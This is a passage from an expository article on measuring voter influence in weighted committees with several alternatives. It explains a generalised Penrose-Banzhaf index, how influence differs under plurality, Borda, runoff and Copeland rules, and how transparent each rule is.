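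| Copeland | 10 percentage points | The largest bloc reaches 50%. |
| Antiplurality | 5 points | The two smaller blocs are equal, with 30% each. |
| Plurality | 2.5 points | The two larger blocs are equal, with 37.5% each. |
| Borda | 1.25 points | The shares are 41.25%, 35% and 23.75%, so that 2w₁ = w₂ + 2w₃. |

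## Measuring a voter's influence over several alternatives

Equivalence classes show which distributions of votes lead to the same decisions, but they do not measure each voter's power. Under plurality, a committee with weights (6,5,3) belongs to the class (3,2,2). This label shows that the largest voter has an advantage over the other two, but not how large the advantage is. The Penrose-Banzhaf index covers only yes-no votes, where it gives each of the three voters 1/2. Kurz and colleagues therefore extend it to any number of alternatives and any voting rule.

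### From changed votes to changed rankings

In a yes-no vote, a voter has a swing if changing its vote would change the outcome. There is only one way to change a vote, but there are many ways to change a ranking. The extended index takes an average over all of them:

1. Draw a preference profile P at random.
2. Replace voter i's ranking Pᵢ with a different ranking Pᵢ′, also chosen at random, and leave the other voters' rankings as they are.
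3. Check whether the committee now elects a different winner.

Let Δ(P; Pᵢ′) be 1 if the winner changes and 0 if it does not. The probability that a random change in voter i's ranking changes the winner is then

Îᵢ = Σ Pr(P) · [1 / (m! − 1)] · Σ Δ(P; Pᵢ′).

The first sum runs over all profiles, and Pr(P) is the probability of profile P. The second sum runs over the m! − 1 rankings that differ from Pᵢ. A value of 0.25 means that one in four changes would produce a different winner.

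The index does not depend on why the ranking changes. The voter may have had second thoughts, sold its vote, made a mistake or learned something new about a candidate. Earlier researchers had counted how often voters can gain by misreporting their preferences, but this index also includes changes from which the voter gains nothing.

Even a dictator scores less than 1 on this scale, because changes in its lower ranks have no effect. With three alternatives, one of the five possible changes leaves the dictator's favourite in first place, so only four change the winner. The proportion is 18 of 23 with four alternatives and 96 of 119 with five. In general, m! − (m − 1)! of the m! − 1 changes matter. Kurz and colleagues divide every voter's result by the dictator's:

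Iᵢ = Îᵢ · (m! − 1) / (m! − (m − 1)!).

A dictator now scores 1 regardless of the number of alternatives, and a null voter scores 0. A voter with a value of 0.5 has half the influence it would have if it held all the votes. The value is no longer a probability when there are more than two alternatives, but it is comparable across different kinds of committees.

Under impartial culture, all (m!)ⁿ profiles are equally likely, and the index becomes a simple ratio, the *generalised Penrose-Banzhaf index*:

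PBᵢ = (number of voter i's swings) / [(m!)ⁿ · (m! − (m − 1)!)].

With several alternatives, a swing for a voter consists of a profile of rankings and a change to that voter's ranking that produces a different winner. The voter's influence is their number of swings divided by the number a dictator would have.

With two alternatives, m! − (m − 1)! equals 1 and the denominator is 2ⁿ. The original index divides by 2ⁿ⁻¹ because it counts coalitions of the other voters. Each coalition corresponds to two profiles here, one in which voter i starts with yes and one with no, so the number of swings and the denominator both double and the two indices are equal. In the committee with weights (6,5,3), each voter has swings at 4 of the 8 yes-no profiles, which again gives 1/2.

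### Counting swings under Borda

Suppose the three voters with 6, 5 and 3 votes submit bca, abc and cba. Under Borda, a has 10 points, b has 20 and c has 12, so b wins. Each voter can change its ranking in five ways:

| New ranking | Winner if voter 1 (6 votes) changes | Winner if voter 2 (5 votes) changes | Winner if voter 3 (3 votes) changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | **a**, 22 points | (current ranking) | b, 20 points |
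| acb | **a**, 22 | **c**, 17 | b, 17 |
| bac | b, 20 | b, 25 | b, 23 |
| bca | (current ranking) | b, 25 | b, 23 |
| cab | **c**, 18 | **c**, 22 | b, 17 |
| cba | **c**, 18 | **c**, 22 | (current ranking) |

Voter 1 has four swings at this profile, as many as a dictator would have. Voter 2 has three, and voter 3 has none. Voter 2 can get c elected instead of b, but it cannot get its favourite, a, elected.

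One can shorten the count by fixing the other two voters' rankings and recording the winner for each of the six rankings a voter might submit. Against abc and cba, voter 1 elects each alternative with two of its six rankings. There are 6 · 6 = 36 ways to choose an old and a new ranking, and the winner stays the same in 2² + 2² + 2² = 12 of them, which leaves 24 swings. Against bca and cba, voter 2 elects b with three rankings and c with three, so it has 36 − 3² − 3² = 18 swings. Here b wins whatever voter 3 submits, so voter 3 has 36 − 6² = 0 swings. Repeating this for all 36 combinations of the other voters' rankings gives the totals for the whole committee.

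A dictator would have 216 · 4 = 864 swings. Kurz and colleagues count 588 for voter 1, 516 for voter 2 and 312 for voter 3, so the index is

(588/864, 516/864, 312/864) ≈ (0.681, 0.597, 0.361).

The largest voter has about two thirds of a dictator's influence and the smallest about one third, although all three are equally powerful in yes-no votes. Multiplying the values by 4/5 gives the probabilities that a random change in a voter's ranking changes the winner, which are 54%, 48% and 29%. As with the original Penrose-Banzhaf index, the values need not add up to 1.

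### Plurality and the number of alternatives

Under plurality, one can derive the values for (6,5,3) by hand, because voter 1's favourite wins unless voters 2 and 3 both vote for the same other alternative.

If voters 2 and 3 have different favourites, voter 1 decides the election as a dictator would. If they have the same favourite, that alternative wins whatever voter 1 does. Under impartial culture, they agree with probability 1/m, so voter 1's influence is

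1 − 1/m.

Voter 2 has no influence if voters 1 and 3 agree. They disagree with probability (m − 1)/m, and voter 2 then decides between their two favourites. Voter 3's favourite wins if voter 2 also names it, and voter 1's wins otherwise. A change matters only if voter 2 switches to or from voter 3's favourite. There are m(m − 1) ways to replace one favourite with another, and 2(m − 1) of them involve a given alternative, which is a fraction of 2/m. Voter 2's influence is therefore

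(m − 1)/m · 2/m = 2(m − 1)/m².

The same reasoning applies to voter 3. With three alternatives, the values are 2/3 for voter 1 and 4/9 for each of the others. With two alternatives, all three formulas give 1/2, as they should.

Voter 1 comes closer to being a dictator as alternatives are added. The two smaller voters can defeat it only by voting for the same rival alternative, and independent voters rarely do so when there are many alternatives. With 100 alternatives, voter 1's influence is 0.99, and each of the others has about 0.02. In the limit, the distribution is (1,0,0). Kurz and colleagues add that this result requires sincere voting and independent preferences. Two shareholders who know they will lose unless they cooperate may well settle on a joint candidate.

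A runoff prevents this concentration of influence. If voters 1 and 2 have different favourites, these two alternatives win the most first places and enter the runoff, where voter 3's ranking decides between them. If voters 1 and 2 agree, voter 3 cannot change the result. Voter 3's influence is 1/2 for any number of alternatives m. As m grows, voters 1 and 2 disagree more often, but this is exactly offset because a smaller share of the changes that would matter for a dictator reverse voter 3's order of their two favourites. Voter 1 can get an alternative elected by ranking it first if voter 3 prefers it to voter 2's favourite. Averaging over all rankings gives voters 1 and 2 an influence of (2m − 1)/(3m) each, which rises from 1/2 towards 2/3.

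The following table gives the influence of the three voters for up to five alternatives:

| Rule | 3 alternatives | 4 alternatives | 5 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.67, 0.44, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.38, 0.38 | 0.80, 0.32, 0.32 |
| Plurality runoff and instant runoff | 0.56, 0.56, 0.50 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.50 |
| Borda | 0.68, 0.60, 0.36 | 0.74, 0.62, 0.36 | 0.76, 0.65, 0.38 |
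| Copeland | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.59, 0.59, 0.59 | 0.61, 0.61, 0.61 |
| Schulze | 0.60, 0.53, 0.53 | 0.66, 0.54, 0.54 | 0.70, 0.55, 0.55 |

Under Copeland, the three voters remain equal because (6,5,3) is equivalent to (1,1,1) for any number of alternatives. Their common value still rises with the number of alternatives. Each voter can affect the winner at more profiles, and this outweighs the drop in the share of relevant changes that have an effect. Kurz and colleagues point out that the drop can outweigh the gain in other committees.

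### Influence that comes from tie-breaking

Alphabetical tie-breaking can affect the index. In the sports club with weights (5,4,3,1), the plurality values reported by Kurz and colleagues are about (0.630, 0.481, 0.444, 0.074). The last voter, who has one vote, can change the result only by creating a tie. This requires the other three to name three different candidates, with the second voter's favourite ahead of the first voter's in the alphabet. The last voter can then raise the second voter's favourite from 4 votes to 5, creating a tie that this candidate wins. This happens in 3 of the 27 combinations of the others' favourites. In those cases the last voter has 2/3 of a dictator's swings, so its influence is 3/27 · 2/3 = 2/27.

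Under antiplurality, even a voter with all the votes is not a dictator, because ties are broken alphabetically. With three alternatives, a wins under the four rankings that do not put it last, and b wins under the other two. The winner changes in 36 − 4² − 2² = 16 of the 36 combinations of an old and a new ranking. It would change in 24 if the voter were a dictator, so the sole voter scores 16/24 = 2/3. With m alternatives, the score is 2/m. At one point, *The Art and Beauty of Voting Power* gives a sole voter the value 1 under every scoring rule, but its conclusion correctly notes that antiplurality is an exception.

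Recording the whole set of tied alternatives instead of a single winner would give this voter a score of 1, because the set changes whenever the voter's last choice changes. Breaking ties in a fixed order can therefore alter the measured influence, although it loses no information about which committees are equivalent.

### Other ways to count

The Penrose-Banzhaf index has more than one natural extension. Kurz and colleagues mention two other extensions that also equal the original index when m = 2. One records only whether a voter has any swing at a given profile. The other counts how many alternatives, apart from the current winner, the voter could make win.

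These measures lead to different conclusions about the plurality committee with weights (6,5,3) and three alternatives. The table expresses each result as a fraction of a dictator's:

| What one counts at each profile | Voter 1 | Voters 2 and 3, each |
|---|---|---|
| Share of changes that alter the winner | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| Whether any change alters the winner | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Number of other winners within reach | 2/3 | 1/3 |

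Each voter can always change the winner when the other two disagree, so the second measure assigns all three voters equal influence. But in that situation voter 1 can get any of the three alternatives elected, whereas voter 2 can choose only between two. The third measure gives this difference the most weight, and the measure that averages over all changes falls between the second and third.

Kurz and colleagues accept that there is no single correct way to measure influence. They quote the game theorist Robert Aumann, who compared solution concepts to road, political and geological maps, each of which emphasises some features at the expense of others. Their measure emphasises how sensitive the outcome is to a voter's preferences.

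One could also limit how much a voter's ranking changes. A switch from abc to acb or bac, which swaps two adjacent alternatives, is more plausible than a switch to cba. Kurz and colleagues report that allowing only swaps of adjacent alternatives does not affect the main patterns in their application to the International Monetary Fund.

Some indices for yes-no votes are harder to extend. The Holler-Packel index counts only minimal winning coalitions, so extending it to committees would first require a counterpart to these coalitions. Kurz and colleagues suggest profiles at which an alternative wins but would lose if any one voter ranked it lower. Napel shows that the index can also give a voter with more votes less power. In the yes-no game [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], the voter with 20 votes belongs to two minimal winning coalitions and each voter with 15 belongs to three, so their index values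 are 2/15 and 3/15.

### Axioms and the average potential

Mathematicians often justify a power index with *axioms*, a list of properties that only this index satisfies. Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley published such a list for the Penrose-Banzhaf index in 1979. Relabelling the voters must not matter, null voters must get 0, and the values must add up to the total number of swings divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. The fourth axiom, the *transfer property*, combines two yes-no games in two ways. One combination passes a proposal if both games would pass it, and the other passes it if at least one would. Each voter's power in the two original games must add up to the same total as its power in the two combinations.

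Suppose, for example, that voter 1 is a dictator in one two-voter game and voter 2 is a dictator in another. Voter 1's power is 1 in the first game and 0 in the second. Voter 1's power is 1/2 in a game where a proposal needs both voters' support, and also 1/2 in a game where either voter's support is enough. Voter 1's power therefore sums to 1 over the first two games and over the last two.

The transfer property does not carry over to several alternatives. If one committee elects b at some profile and another elects c, no winner corresponds to "b and c" or "b or c". In 2019, Kurz and colleagues reported that they had tried and failed to find suitable axioms. In the later version of their paper, they succeeded with a different approach, which Irinel Dragan and Karl Michael Ortmann had used for yes-no games in the 1990s.

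This approach uses a *potential*, a function Q that assigns one number to each game. A voter's power is the amount by which Q falls when that voter leaves. For yes-no games with n voters, Q is the number of winning coalitions divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. Three equal voters under majority rule have four winning coalitions, so Q = 4/2² = 1. Without voter 3, only {1,2} wins, so Q = 1/2¹ = 1/2. Voter 3's power is therefore 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, the same as its Penrose-Banzhaf value.

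In a yes-no game, removing a voter amounts to fixing its vote at no. In a committee game, one could fix the voter's ranking in m! ways, and each leaves the other voters with a different game. Kurz and colleagues take the average over all of them. An index I has an *average potential* if some function Q satisfies

Iᵢ(G) = Q(G) − (1/m!) · Σ Q(G without i, with i's ranking fixed at π)

for every committee G and every voter i, where the sum runs over all m! rankings π.

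For the generalised Penrose-Banzhaf index, Q is the sum of all voters' values. In the Borda committee with weights (6,5,3), Q is (588 + 516 + 312)/864 = 1416/864. Fixing voter 3's ranking in each of the six possible ways gives six smaller committees, which together contain all the swings of voters 1 and 2. The average of Q over these committees is (588 + 516)/864 = 1104/864. Q for the full committee exceeds this average by 312/864, which is voter 3's influence.

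Kurz and colleagues prove that no other index both has an average potential and *distributes the swings*, meaning that its values add up to the total number of swings divided by the number a dictator would have. Adding up the equation for Iᵢ over all n voters shows why. The number of swings determines the left side, and the right side contains n · Q(G) and the values of Q for committees with one voter fewer. Starting with Q = 0 for a committee without voters, one can therefore calculate Q for one voter, then for two, and so on. Each step allows only one value, so the index is unique.

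This result does not settle whether the index is the right measure of influence. Requiring the values to add up to the number of swings assumes that swings are the right thing to count. Someone who would rather count the alternatives a voter can make win would reject that requirement. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, argue that axioms add no justification even to the original index, because its meaning as a probability is justification enough. Napel and Widgrén (2002), in *Strategic Power Revisited*, similarly say that axioms usually clarify the measuring tool but not what it measures. For committees with several alternatives, too, the direct description in terms of changed rankings is easier to assess than the average potential.

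### Voters with similar preferences

The calculations so far assume an impartial culture, in which all rankings are equally likely and voters' rankings are independent. Kurz and colleagues consider independence harder to defend than equal likelihood. Committee members usually discuss the candidates before they vote, which probably makes their rankings more similar.

Another assumption about voters' preferences is the *impartial anonymous culture*. Only the number of voters who hold each ranking matters, not who they are, and every possible list of these numbers is equally likely. In a yes-no vote among three voters, there can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 votes for yes. Each of these outcomes has probability 1/4, so the voters are unanimous half of the time, compared with a quarter of the time if each voter tossed a fair coin.

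This change turns the Penrose-Banzhaf index into the Shapley-Shubik index. Under majority rule with three equal voters, a voter has a swing when the other two disagree, which is the case at four of the eight profiles. If all profiles are equally likely, these four have a total probability of 4 · 1/8 = 1/2, which is the voter's Penrose-Banzhaf index. Under the new assumption, each of the four has probability 1/4 · 1/3 = 1/12 because its votes split two to one, so the voter's Shapley-Shubik index is 4 · 1/12 = 1/3.

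Napel describes another way to see the difference in yes-no votes, which he traces to Philip Straffin. Each voter supports a proposal with some probability p. If each voter has a separate p, drawn with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely, a voter's chance of being decisive is the Penrose-Banzhaf index. If all voters share a single p drawn the same way, that chance is the Shapley-Shubik index. The second model suits voters who judge proposals by common standards, since some proposals then appeal to nearly everyone and others to almost nobody.

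With three voters and three alternatives, there are 56 lists. Treating them as equally likely makes agreement more common:

| Voters' rankings | Number of lists | Probability under impartial culture | Probability if all lists are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three the same | 6 | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| two the same, one different | 30 | 41.7% | 53.6% |
| all three different | 20 | 55.6% | 35.7% |

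Using these probabilities in the formula for Iᵢ gives the *generalised Shapley-Shubik index*. For the Borda committee with weights (6,5,3), its values are (0.616, 0.554, 0.304), compared with (0.681, 0.597, 0.361) under impartial culture. All three values are lower because one voter can seldom change the result when the others agree.

The three new values measure influence under a particular kind of similarity between voters. They add up to 1.47, so unlike the original Shapley-Shubik values, they are not shares of a prize unless one rescales them.

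### The Pólya urn

To vary how similar the voters' rankings are, Kurz and colleagues use an urn model that Florian Eggenberger and George Pólya introduced in 1923 and Sven Berg first applied to voting in 1985. The urn initially contains one ball for each of the m! rankings. Each voter in turn draws a ball, adopts its ranking, and returns it with α more balls of the same ranking. If α = 0, the voters are independent, which is the impartial culture. If α = 1, the result is the impartial anonymous culture. Larger values make the voters more alike. If α = −1, the drawn ball stays out of the urn, so no two voters have the same ranking.

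For the plurality committee with weights (6,5,3), one can calculate the effect on voter 1 directly. Suppose one draws for voter 2 and then for voter 3. After the first draw, the urn contains m! + α balls, and (m − 1)! + α of them have voter 2's favourite at the top. Voter 1 has a dictator's influence unless voter 3 draws one of these, so its value is

(m! − (m − 1)!) / (m! + α).

| α | 3 alternatives | 5 alternatives |
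|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0 (impartial culture) | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 1 (impartial anonymous culture) | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| 25 | 0.13 | 0.66 |

The same α has a much smaller effect with five alternatives than with three because one additional ball makes little difference among 120. Two voters have identical rankings with probability (1 + α)/(m! + α). For α = 1, this is 2/7 with three alternatives, compared with 1/6 for independent voters. With five alternatives, it is 2/121, compared with 1/120. The degree of similarity under the impartial anonymous culture therefore depends on the number of alternatives, which makes results for different numbers harder to compare.

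Greater similarity between voters' preferences can slightly increase a voter's influence. With five alternatives, voters 2 and 3 each have an influence of 0.3200 under impartial culture and 0.3203 under the impartial anonymous culture. Voter 2 can affect the result only if voters 1 and 3 disagree, and the probability of this falls from 80% to 79.3%. But when they disagree, voter 2 is more likely to share voter 3's favourite. If voter 2 does share it, any change of favourite makes voter 1's favourite win. Otherwise, voter 2 can change the result only by switching to voter 3's favourite. As α grows further, the falling probability of disagreement outweighs this effect, and all three voters lose influence.

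Most of Kurz and colleagues' comparisons between voting rules give the same result for α = 0 and α = 1, which is reassuring. But the urn treats all voters alike, so it cannot represent a committee in which voters 2 and 3 are allies and voter 1 is their opponent. If the two allies always have the same favourite, voter 1 has no influence under plurality, even though its index value with three alternatives is 2/3.

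### The dispute over a priori power

All of these indices measure *a priori* power, which voters derive from the rules alone, regardless of their actual preferences. In *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* (1999), the political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis rejected this approach for the European Union. Their main objections were that power indices either ignore what governments want or include it in ways that give unstable results, and that the indices cannot represent the strategic effects of legislative procedures, particularly the power to decide which proposals come to a vote. They concluded that one has to model the procedures as games between strategic players. In 2001, they called for "a moratorium on the proliferation of index-based studies".

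Garrett and Tsebelis also argued that the indices make cooperation look irrational. In one study, the normalised Penrose-Banzhaf values of four Mediterranean members of the EU Council added up to 0.322, but a bloc of all four had only 0.247. They asked why governments would form a bloc if it reduced their power.

Felsenthal and Machover explain that this argument fails because influence is not a share of a prize. The normalised values measure a voter's influence relative to everyone else's. In absolute terms, the bloc would be decisive with probability 0.355, while its four members' separate probabilities add up to 0.325. That sum has no clear meaning, though, because several countries can be decisive in the same vote. Members considering a bloc should mainly care how much influence it would have, and they might accept that other countries also gain some.

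The objection about preferences is more serious. Felsenthal and Machover agree that a priori indices leave preferences out, but consider this necessary when designing a constitution. Voting weights should not depend on which governments happen to be allies, since governments change and alliances vary by subject. Britain and Spain might disagree on fishing but agree on other subjects. Studying actual power requires information about preferences, and a priori power can then serve as a benchmark. The difference between the two would show how much of a country's power comes from the current political situation rather than from the rules.

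Napel and Widgrén likewise distinguish between deciding which voting weights would be fair and advising a government during a specific negotiation. They think the countries' particular interests should matter only for the advice, which also requires knowing how the procedure works. They reject the proposed moratorium but agree that researchers had paid too little attention to strategy.

Bernard Steunenberg, Dieter Schmidtchen and Christian Koboldt had tried to bring the two approaches together by measuring how close the outcome of a strategic game is, on average, to what each player wants. Felsenthal and Machover showed that this measure is a constant multiple of the Penrose-Banzhaf index if preferences are independent and the set of possible outcomes is perfectly symmetric, so that each voter is equally likely to prefer the proposal or the status quo. Napel and Widgrén object that closeness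 to the outcome indicates success, which may be due to luck. They propose comparing the actual outcome with one that the player could have brought about by acting differently. The index for weighted committees likewise compares the winners before and after a voter changes its ranking.

Calculation can partly show how much the strategic details matter. In *Strategic vs. Non-strategic Voting Power in the EU Council of Ministers*, Napel and Widgrén examined a procedure in which the European Commission makes a proposal that the Council can accept by a qualified majority but amend only unanimously. They calculated how strongly the outcome depends on each country's preferences if everyone acts strategically, and compared the results with the traditional indices.

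The two methods gave the countries similar relative power when the Commission's preferences came from the same distribution as those of the Council members, but substantially different relative power when the Commission's position was close to the middle of the Council. In the second case, the Commission can often pass exactly the policy it wants, and a country's decisive position in the Council has no effect on the result. A traditional index still counts such positions, which are not distributed equally between large and small countries. Traditional indices can therefore be a good approximation, but judging whether they are requires some information about whoever controls the agenda.

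The indices for weighted committees answer one long-standing criticism, that researchers applied yes-no measures to decisions with more than two options. Two other criticisms still apply, that the indices assume sincere voting and a fixed set of candidates, and that they give every ranking the same probability. Kurz and colleagues say that one could also analyse strategic voters, but would first have to work out how they would vote in equilibrium, which is generally difficult. They warn against mistaking the results for the actual influence of an institution's members. Hörner and colleagues find that even the traditional yes-no indices are a good approximation of a different quantity, how often voters get the outcomes they want.

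Assuming equal probabilities also causes a problem. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, object that the results depend on how one divides the possible "states of the world". The same objection applies to the weighted committee index. Suppose a company's committee with weights (6,5,3) chooses between the present site and a new one in another town. Voter 1's influence is 1/2. If the new town offers two nearly identical plots and the committee votes by plurality on all three sites, voter 1's influence rises to 2/3, although the voters may care only about which town it is. Impartial culture treats the two plots as unrelated, so voters 2 and 3 often split their votes between them. Real voters who want to move might do the same, or they might agree on a plot beforehand, in which case voter 1 gains nothing from the added plot.

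## Which voting rule gives which voter more influence

If each voter in the committee with weights (6,5,3) wanted as much influence as possible, the three would disagree about which rule to adopt. The table lists the best and second-best rule for each voter, out of plurality, plurality runoff, Borda and Copeland:

| Voter | 3 alternatives | 4 alternatives | 5 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 votes | Borda 0.68, plurality 0.67 | plurality 0.75, Borda 0.74 | plurality 0.80, Borda 0.76 |
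| 5 votes | Borda 0.60, runoff 0.56 | Borda 0.62, Copeland 0.59 | Borda 0.65, Copeland 0.61 |
| 3 votes | Copeland 0.55, runoff 0.50 | Copeland 0.59, runoff 0.50 | Copeland 0.61, runoff 0.50 |

Plurality is the only one of these rules under which adding alternatives helps one voter at the expense of the others. Borda creates the largest gap in influence between the second and third voters, so it is the best rule for the second voter and, with three or four alternatives, the worst for the third.

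### Comparing rules for every distribution of votes

Kurz and colleagues extended the comparison to all distributions of votes among three voters. They compared two rules at a time, colouring each point of the triangle map by the rule that gives voter 1 more influence. One map per pair is enough, because relabelling the voters turns it into the map for voter 2 or voter 3. These maps assume three alternatives and an impartial culture. Further maps show which of all the rules gives voter 1 the most influence, for three and four alternatives.

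Exact weights rarely matter under plurality, runoff and Copeland. If no voter has half of the votes and all three weights differ, the weights affect the winner under plurality or a runoff only through their order, and under Copeland not at all. The influence values for (6,5,3) therefore also apply to vote shares of 49%, 48% and 3%, or of 35%, 34% and 31%. A voter with a majority is a dictator under all three rules. In *Voting Rules and Voting Success in Weighted Committees and Shareholder Meetings*, Hörner, Mayer and Napel (2024) count seven equivalence classes for a runoff with three voters, but five require exact equalities between weights.

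In a committee of three voters, the one with the most votes has more influence under plurality than under Copeland or a runoff, and the other two have less. When all three name different favourites, plurality elects the favourite of the voter with the most votes. Under a runoff or Copeland's pairwise votes, the outcome depends instead on which of the remaining candidates the other voters prefer.

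The comparison between Copeland and a runoff is less clear. Kurz and colleagues write that Copeland gives more influence than a runoff to any voter with at least the second-most votes. But in their figures for three alternatives, each of the two larger voters has slightly more influence under a runoff (120/216) than under Copeland (119/216). The smallest voter has clearly more influence under Copeland (0.55) than under a runoff (0.50), because its favourite cannot reach the runoff unless another voter also ranks that alternative first. With four or five alternatives, all three voters have more influence under Copeland.

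An earlier version of the study by Kurz and colleagues includes the Schulze rule. The largest voter has more influence under plurality than under Schulze, and more under Schulze than under Copeland. This order is reversed for the other two voters. Schulze gives the largest and smallest voters more influence than a runoff does, and the middle voter less.

### Borda against plurality

Borda responds to weights in much more detail, so comparing it with plurality requires several cases. The examples below are for three alternatives and use the same count of swings as for (6,5,3):

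| Vote shares (%) | Influence under Borda | Influence under plurality |
|---|---|---|
| 55, 25, 20 | 0.90, 0.26, 0.26 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 45, 30, 25 | 0.79, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.67, 0.44, 0.44 |
| 43, 36, 21, from weights (6,5,3) | 0.68, 0.60, 0.36 | 0.67, 0.44, 0.44 |
| 36, 33, 31 | 0.67, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.67, 0.44, 0.44 |
| 35, 34, 31 | 0.61, 0.61, 0.43 | 0.67, 0.44, 0.44 |

A voter with a majority of the votes should choose plurality, which makes it a dictator, whereas Borda does so only if it has more than 2/3 of the votes. The other voters then have no influence under plurality but usually have some under Borda, so Borda is at least as good for them. With weights (30,20,1), however, the smallest voter has no influence under either rule.

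A voter with the most votes but no majority generally does at least as well under Borda as under plurality. If the other two voters agree on a favourite, the largest voter cannot stop it from winning under plurality, but can sometimes defeat it under Borda by ranking it last. For example, suppose the voters have shares of 45%, 30% and 25%, and the two smaller voters submit the rankings abc and acb. If the largest submits bca, b beats a by 120 points to 110.

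There is an exception when the weights are fairly similar. In Mayer's example of (35,34,31), plurality is better for the largest voter, whose one-vote lead decides every three-way split. Under Borda, the largest voter has no more influence than the second voter. The exception applies when the second voter has more than a third of the votes and 2w₁ is less than w₂ + 2w₃. Such cases make up 2/15, or about 13%, of the area of the map in which a given voter has the most votes but no majority.

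When no voter has a majority, the second-largest voter should choose Borda if it has more than a third of the votes, because it can then sometimes prevail even when the other two agree completely. Suppose the other two both submit the ranking abc and the second-largest voter submits bca. Alternative a gets two points for each of the other two voters' votes, while b gets one point for each of those votes and two for each of the second-largest voter's. Alternative b wins if twice the second-largest voter's weight exceeds the combined weight of the other two, that is, if it has more than a third of the total. Under plurality, a always wins with these rankings.

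The smallest of three voters has more influence under plurality than under Borda if the other two each have between a third and half of the votes. Plurality then gives it as much influence as the second-largest voter, whereas Borda gives the second-largest voter more. With weights (6,5,3), the smallest voter's influence is 0.44 under plurality and 0.36 under Borda.

The remaining case is a voter with less than a third of the votes when one of the other two also has less than a third. Plurality is better for this voter if the largest voter is close enough to a majority, and Borda is better otherwise. Kurz and colleagues put the dividing line where the largest voter's shortfall from 50% equals a quarter of the other opponent's share. For a voter with 25% facing opponents with 45% and 30%, the shortfall is 5 points and a quarter of 30 is 7.5, so plurality is better. For a voter with 31% facing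 36% and 33%, the shortfall is 14 points and a quarter of 33 is 8.25, so Borda is better.

This threshold has to do with how easily the two smaller voters can defeat the largest. Under plurality, they succeed whenever they share a favourite, but under Borda they may still fail if one of them ranks the largest voter's favourite second. Suppose the voters with 45%, 30% and 25% of the votes submit the rankings abc, cab and cba. Alternative a wins with 120 points to 110 for c, although 55% of the votes rank c first. If the shares are 36%, 33% and 31% and the rankings stay the same, c wins by 128 to 105.

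### The best rule for each voter

Combining these comparisons gives a guide for anyone who can choose the rule before knowing the voters' preferences. Kurz and colleagues jokingly call it a map for chairs who want to maximise their influence, and add that it also gives the other voters evidence of bias. For three alternatives, three different weights and no majority, it amounts to this:

- The largest voter should choose Borda, except in the cases with similar weights where plurality is better. If only the largest voter has more than a third of the votes, the two rules can give it the same influence.
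- The second-largest should usually choose Borda if it has more than a third of the votes, and a runoff if it has less. One exception is a committee with weights (46,34,20), where the second voter has 0.54 under Borda and 0.56 under a runoff.
- The smallest should always choose Copeland.

With four alternatives, a runoff is no longer the best rule for any voter, because Copeland gives each voter more influence. The largest voter in the committee with weights (6,5,3) also now has more influence under plurality than under Borda, as the first table shows.

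### Transparency

Someone designing a constitution may care more about whether influence matches the published weights than about any one voter's influence. Kurz and colleagues call a rule *transparent* if influence and weights are closely aligned. They point out that governments often negotiate weights on behalf of citizens who do not know that votes and power differ. Transparency was a major concern in the "Jagiellonian Compromise", a proposal for voting in the Council of the European Union. A transparent rule avoids cases like that of Luxembourg, whose vote could not affect decisions under the Council's early weighted rule.

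To measure transparency, one converts weights and influence values into shares that each add up to 100%, and sums the differences without regard to sign:

d = Σ | wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ) − PBᵢ / (PB₁ + … + PBₙ) |.

A smaller distance d means a more transparent rule. With weights (6,5,3), the vote shares are 42.9%, 35.7% and 21.4%. For three alternatives, the results are:

| Rule | Shares of influence (%) | Distance d |
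|---|---|---|
| Borda | 41.5, 36.4, 22.0 | 2.66% |
| Plurality | 42.9, 28.6, 28.6 | 14.29% |
| Runoff | 34.5, 34.5, 31.0 | 19.21% |
| Copeland | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 23.81% |

Under plurality, the largest voter's influence exactly matches its share of the votes. Plurality's distance comes entirely from giving the voters with 5 and 3 votes the same influence. With five alternatives, plurality's distance rises to 27% because the largest voter gains influence, while Borda's falls to 0.6%.

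Borda is the most transparent of these rules for most weight distributions, partly because it has more equivalence classes. Each of the other rules produces the same distribution of influence in every committee with three different weights and no majority voter, so influence matches the weights only if they happen to be close to that distribution. Kurz and colleagues also observe that scoring rules with more classes usually match the weights more closely. Borda's advantage is especially large when one voter has a small majority. With shares of 55%, 25% and 20%, the distance between influence and weights is 16% under Borda and 90% under the other three rules, which make the largest voter a dictator.

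For some weights, other rules are a closer match than Borda. With weights (3,2,2) and three alternatives, influence under plurality is exactly proportional to the votes, so the distance is zero. With (35,34,31), the distance is 1.0% for a runoff, 4.7% for Copeland, 9.9% for Borda and 15.7% for plurality. When the weights are even closer to equal, Copeland can be the best match.

Kurz and colleagues also find that, with randomly drawn weights, the average gap between a voter's share of the votes and its share of influence is zero under every rule. But the gaps vary more under plurality, a runoff or Copeland than under Borda, so a voter that does not yet know its weight is least likely to face a large mismatch under Borda.

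### Voters with similar preferences

These results assume that the voters' rankings are independent. To test them, Kurz and colleagues repeated the calculations for the impartial anonymous culture, under which voters agree more often, and most of the recommendations stayed the same. In the committee with weights (6,5,3), Borda is still the best rule for the second voter and Copeland for the third, with three, four or five alternatives. The largest voter still does best under Borda with three alternatives and plurality with five. With four, Borda now has a slight advantage, 0.723 to 0.720.

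Plurality still gives the largest voter more influence than Copeland or a runoff does, and gives the other two voters less. Copeland and a runoff are so close that their order is less stable. With four alternatives, the two larger voters now have slightly more influence under a runoff (0.5631) than under Copeland (0.5623), whereas they had more under Copeland when preferences were independent.

The transparency ranking also holds for three alternatives. The distances are 3.7% for Borda, 15.0% for plurality, 18.7% for a runoff and 23.8% for Copeland. Across all weight distributions, Kurz and colleagues find some areas where the most transparent rule changes. For example, plurality is the most transparent rule in some committees with independent preferences, but Borda becomes the most transparent when preferences are similar.

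### Equality as a goal

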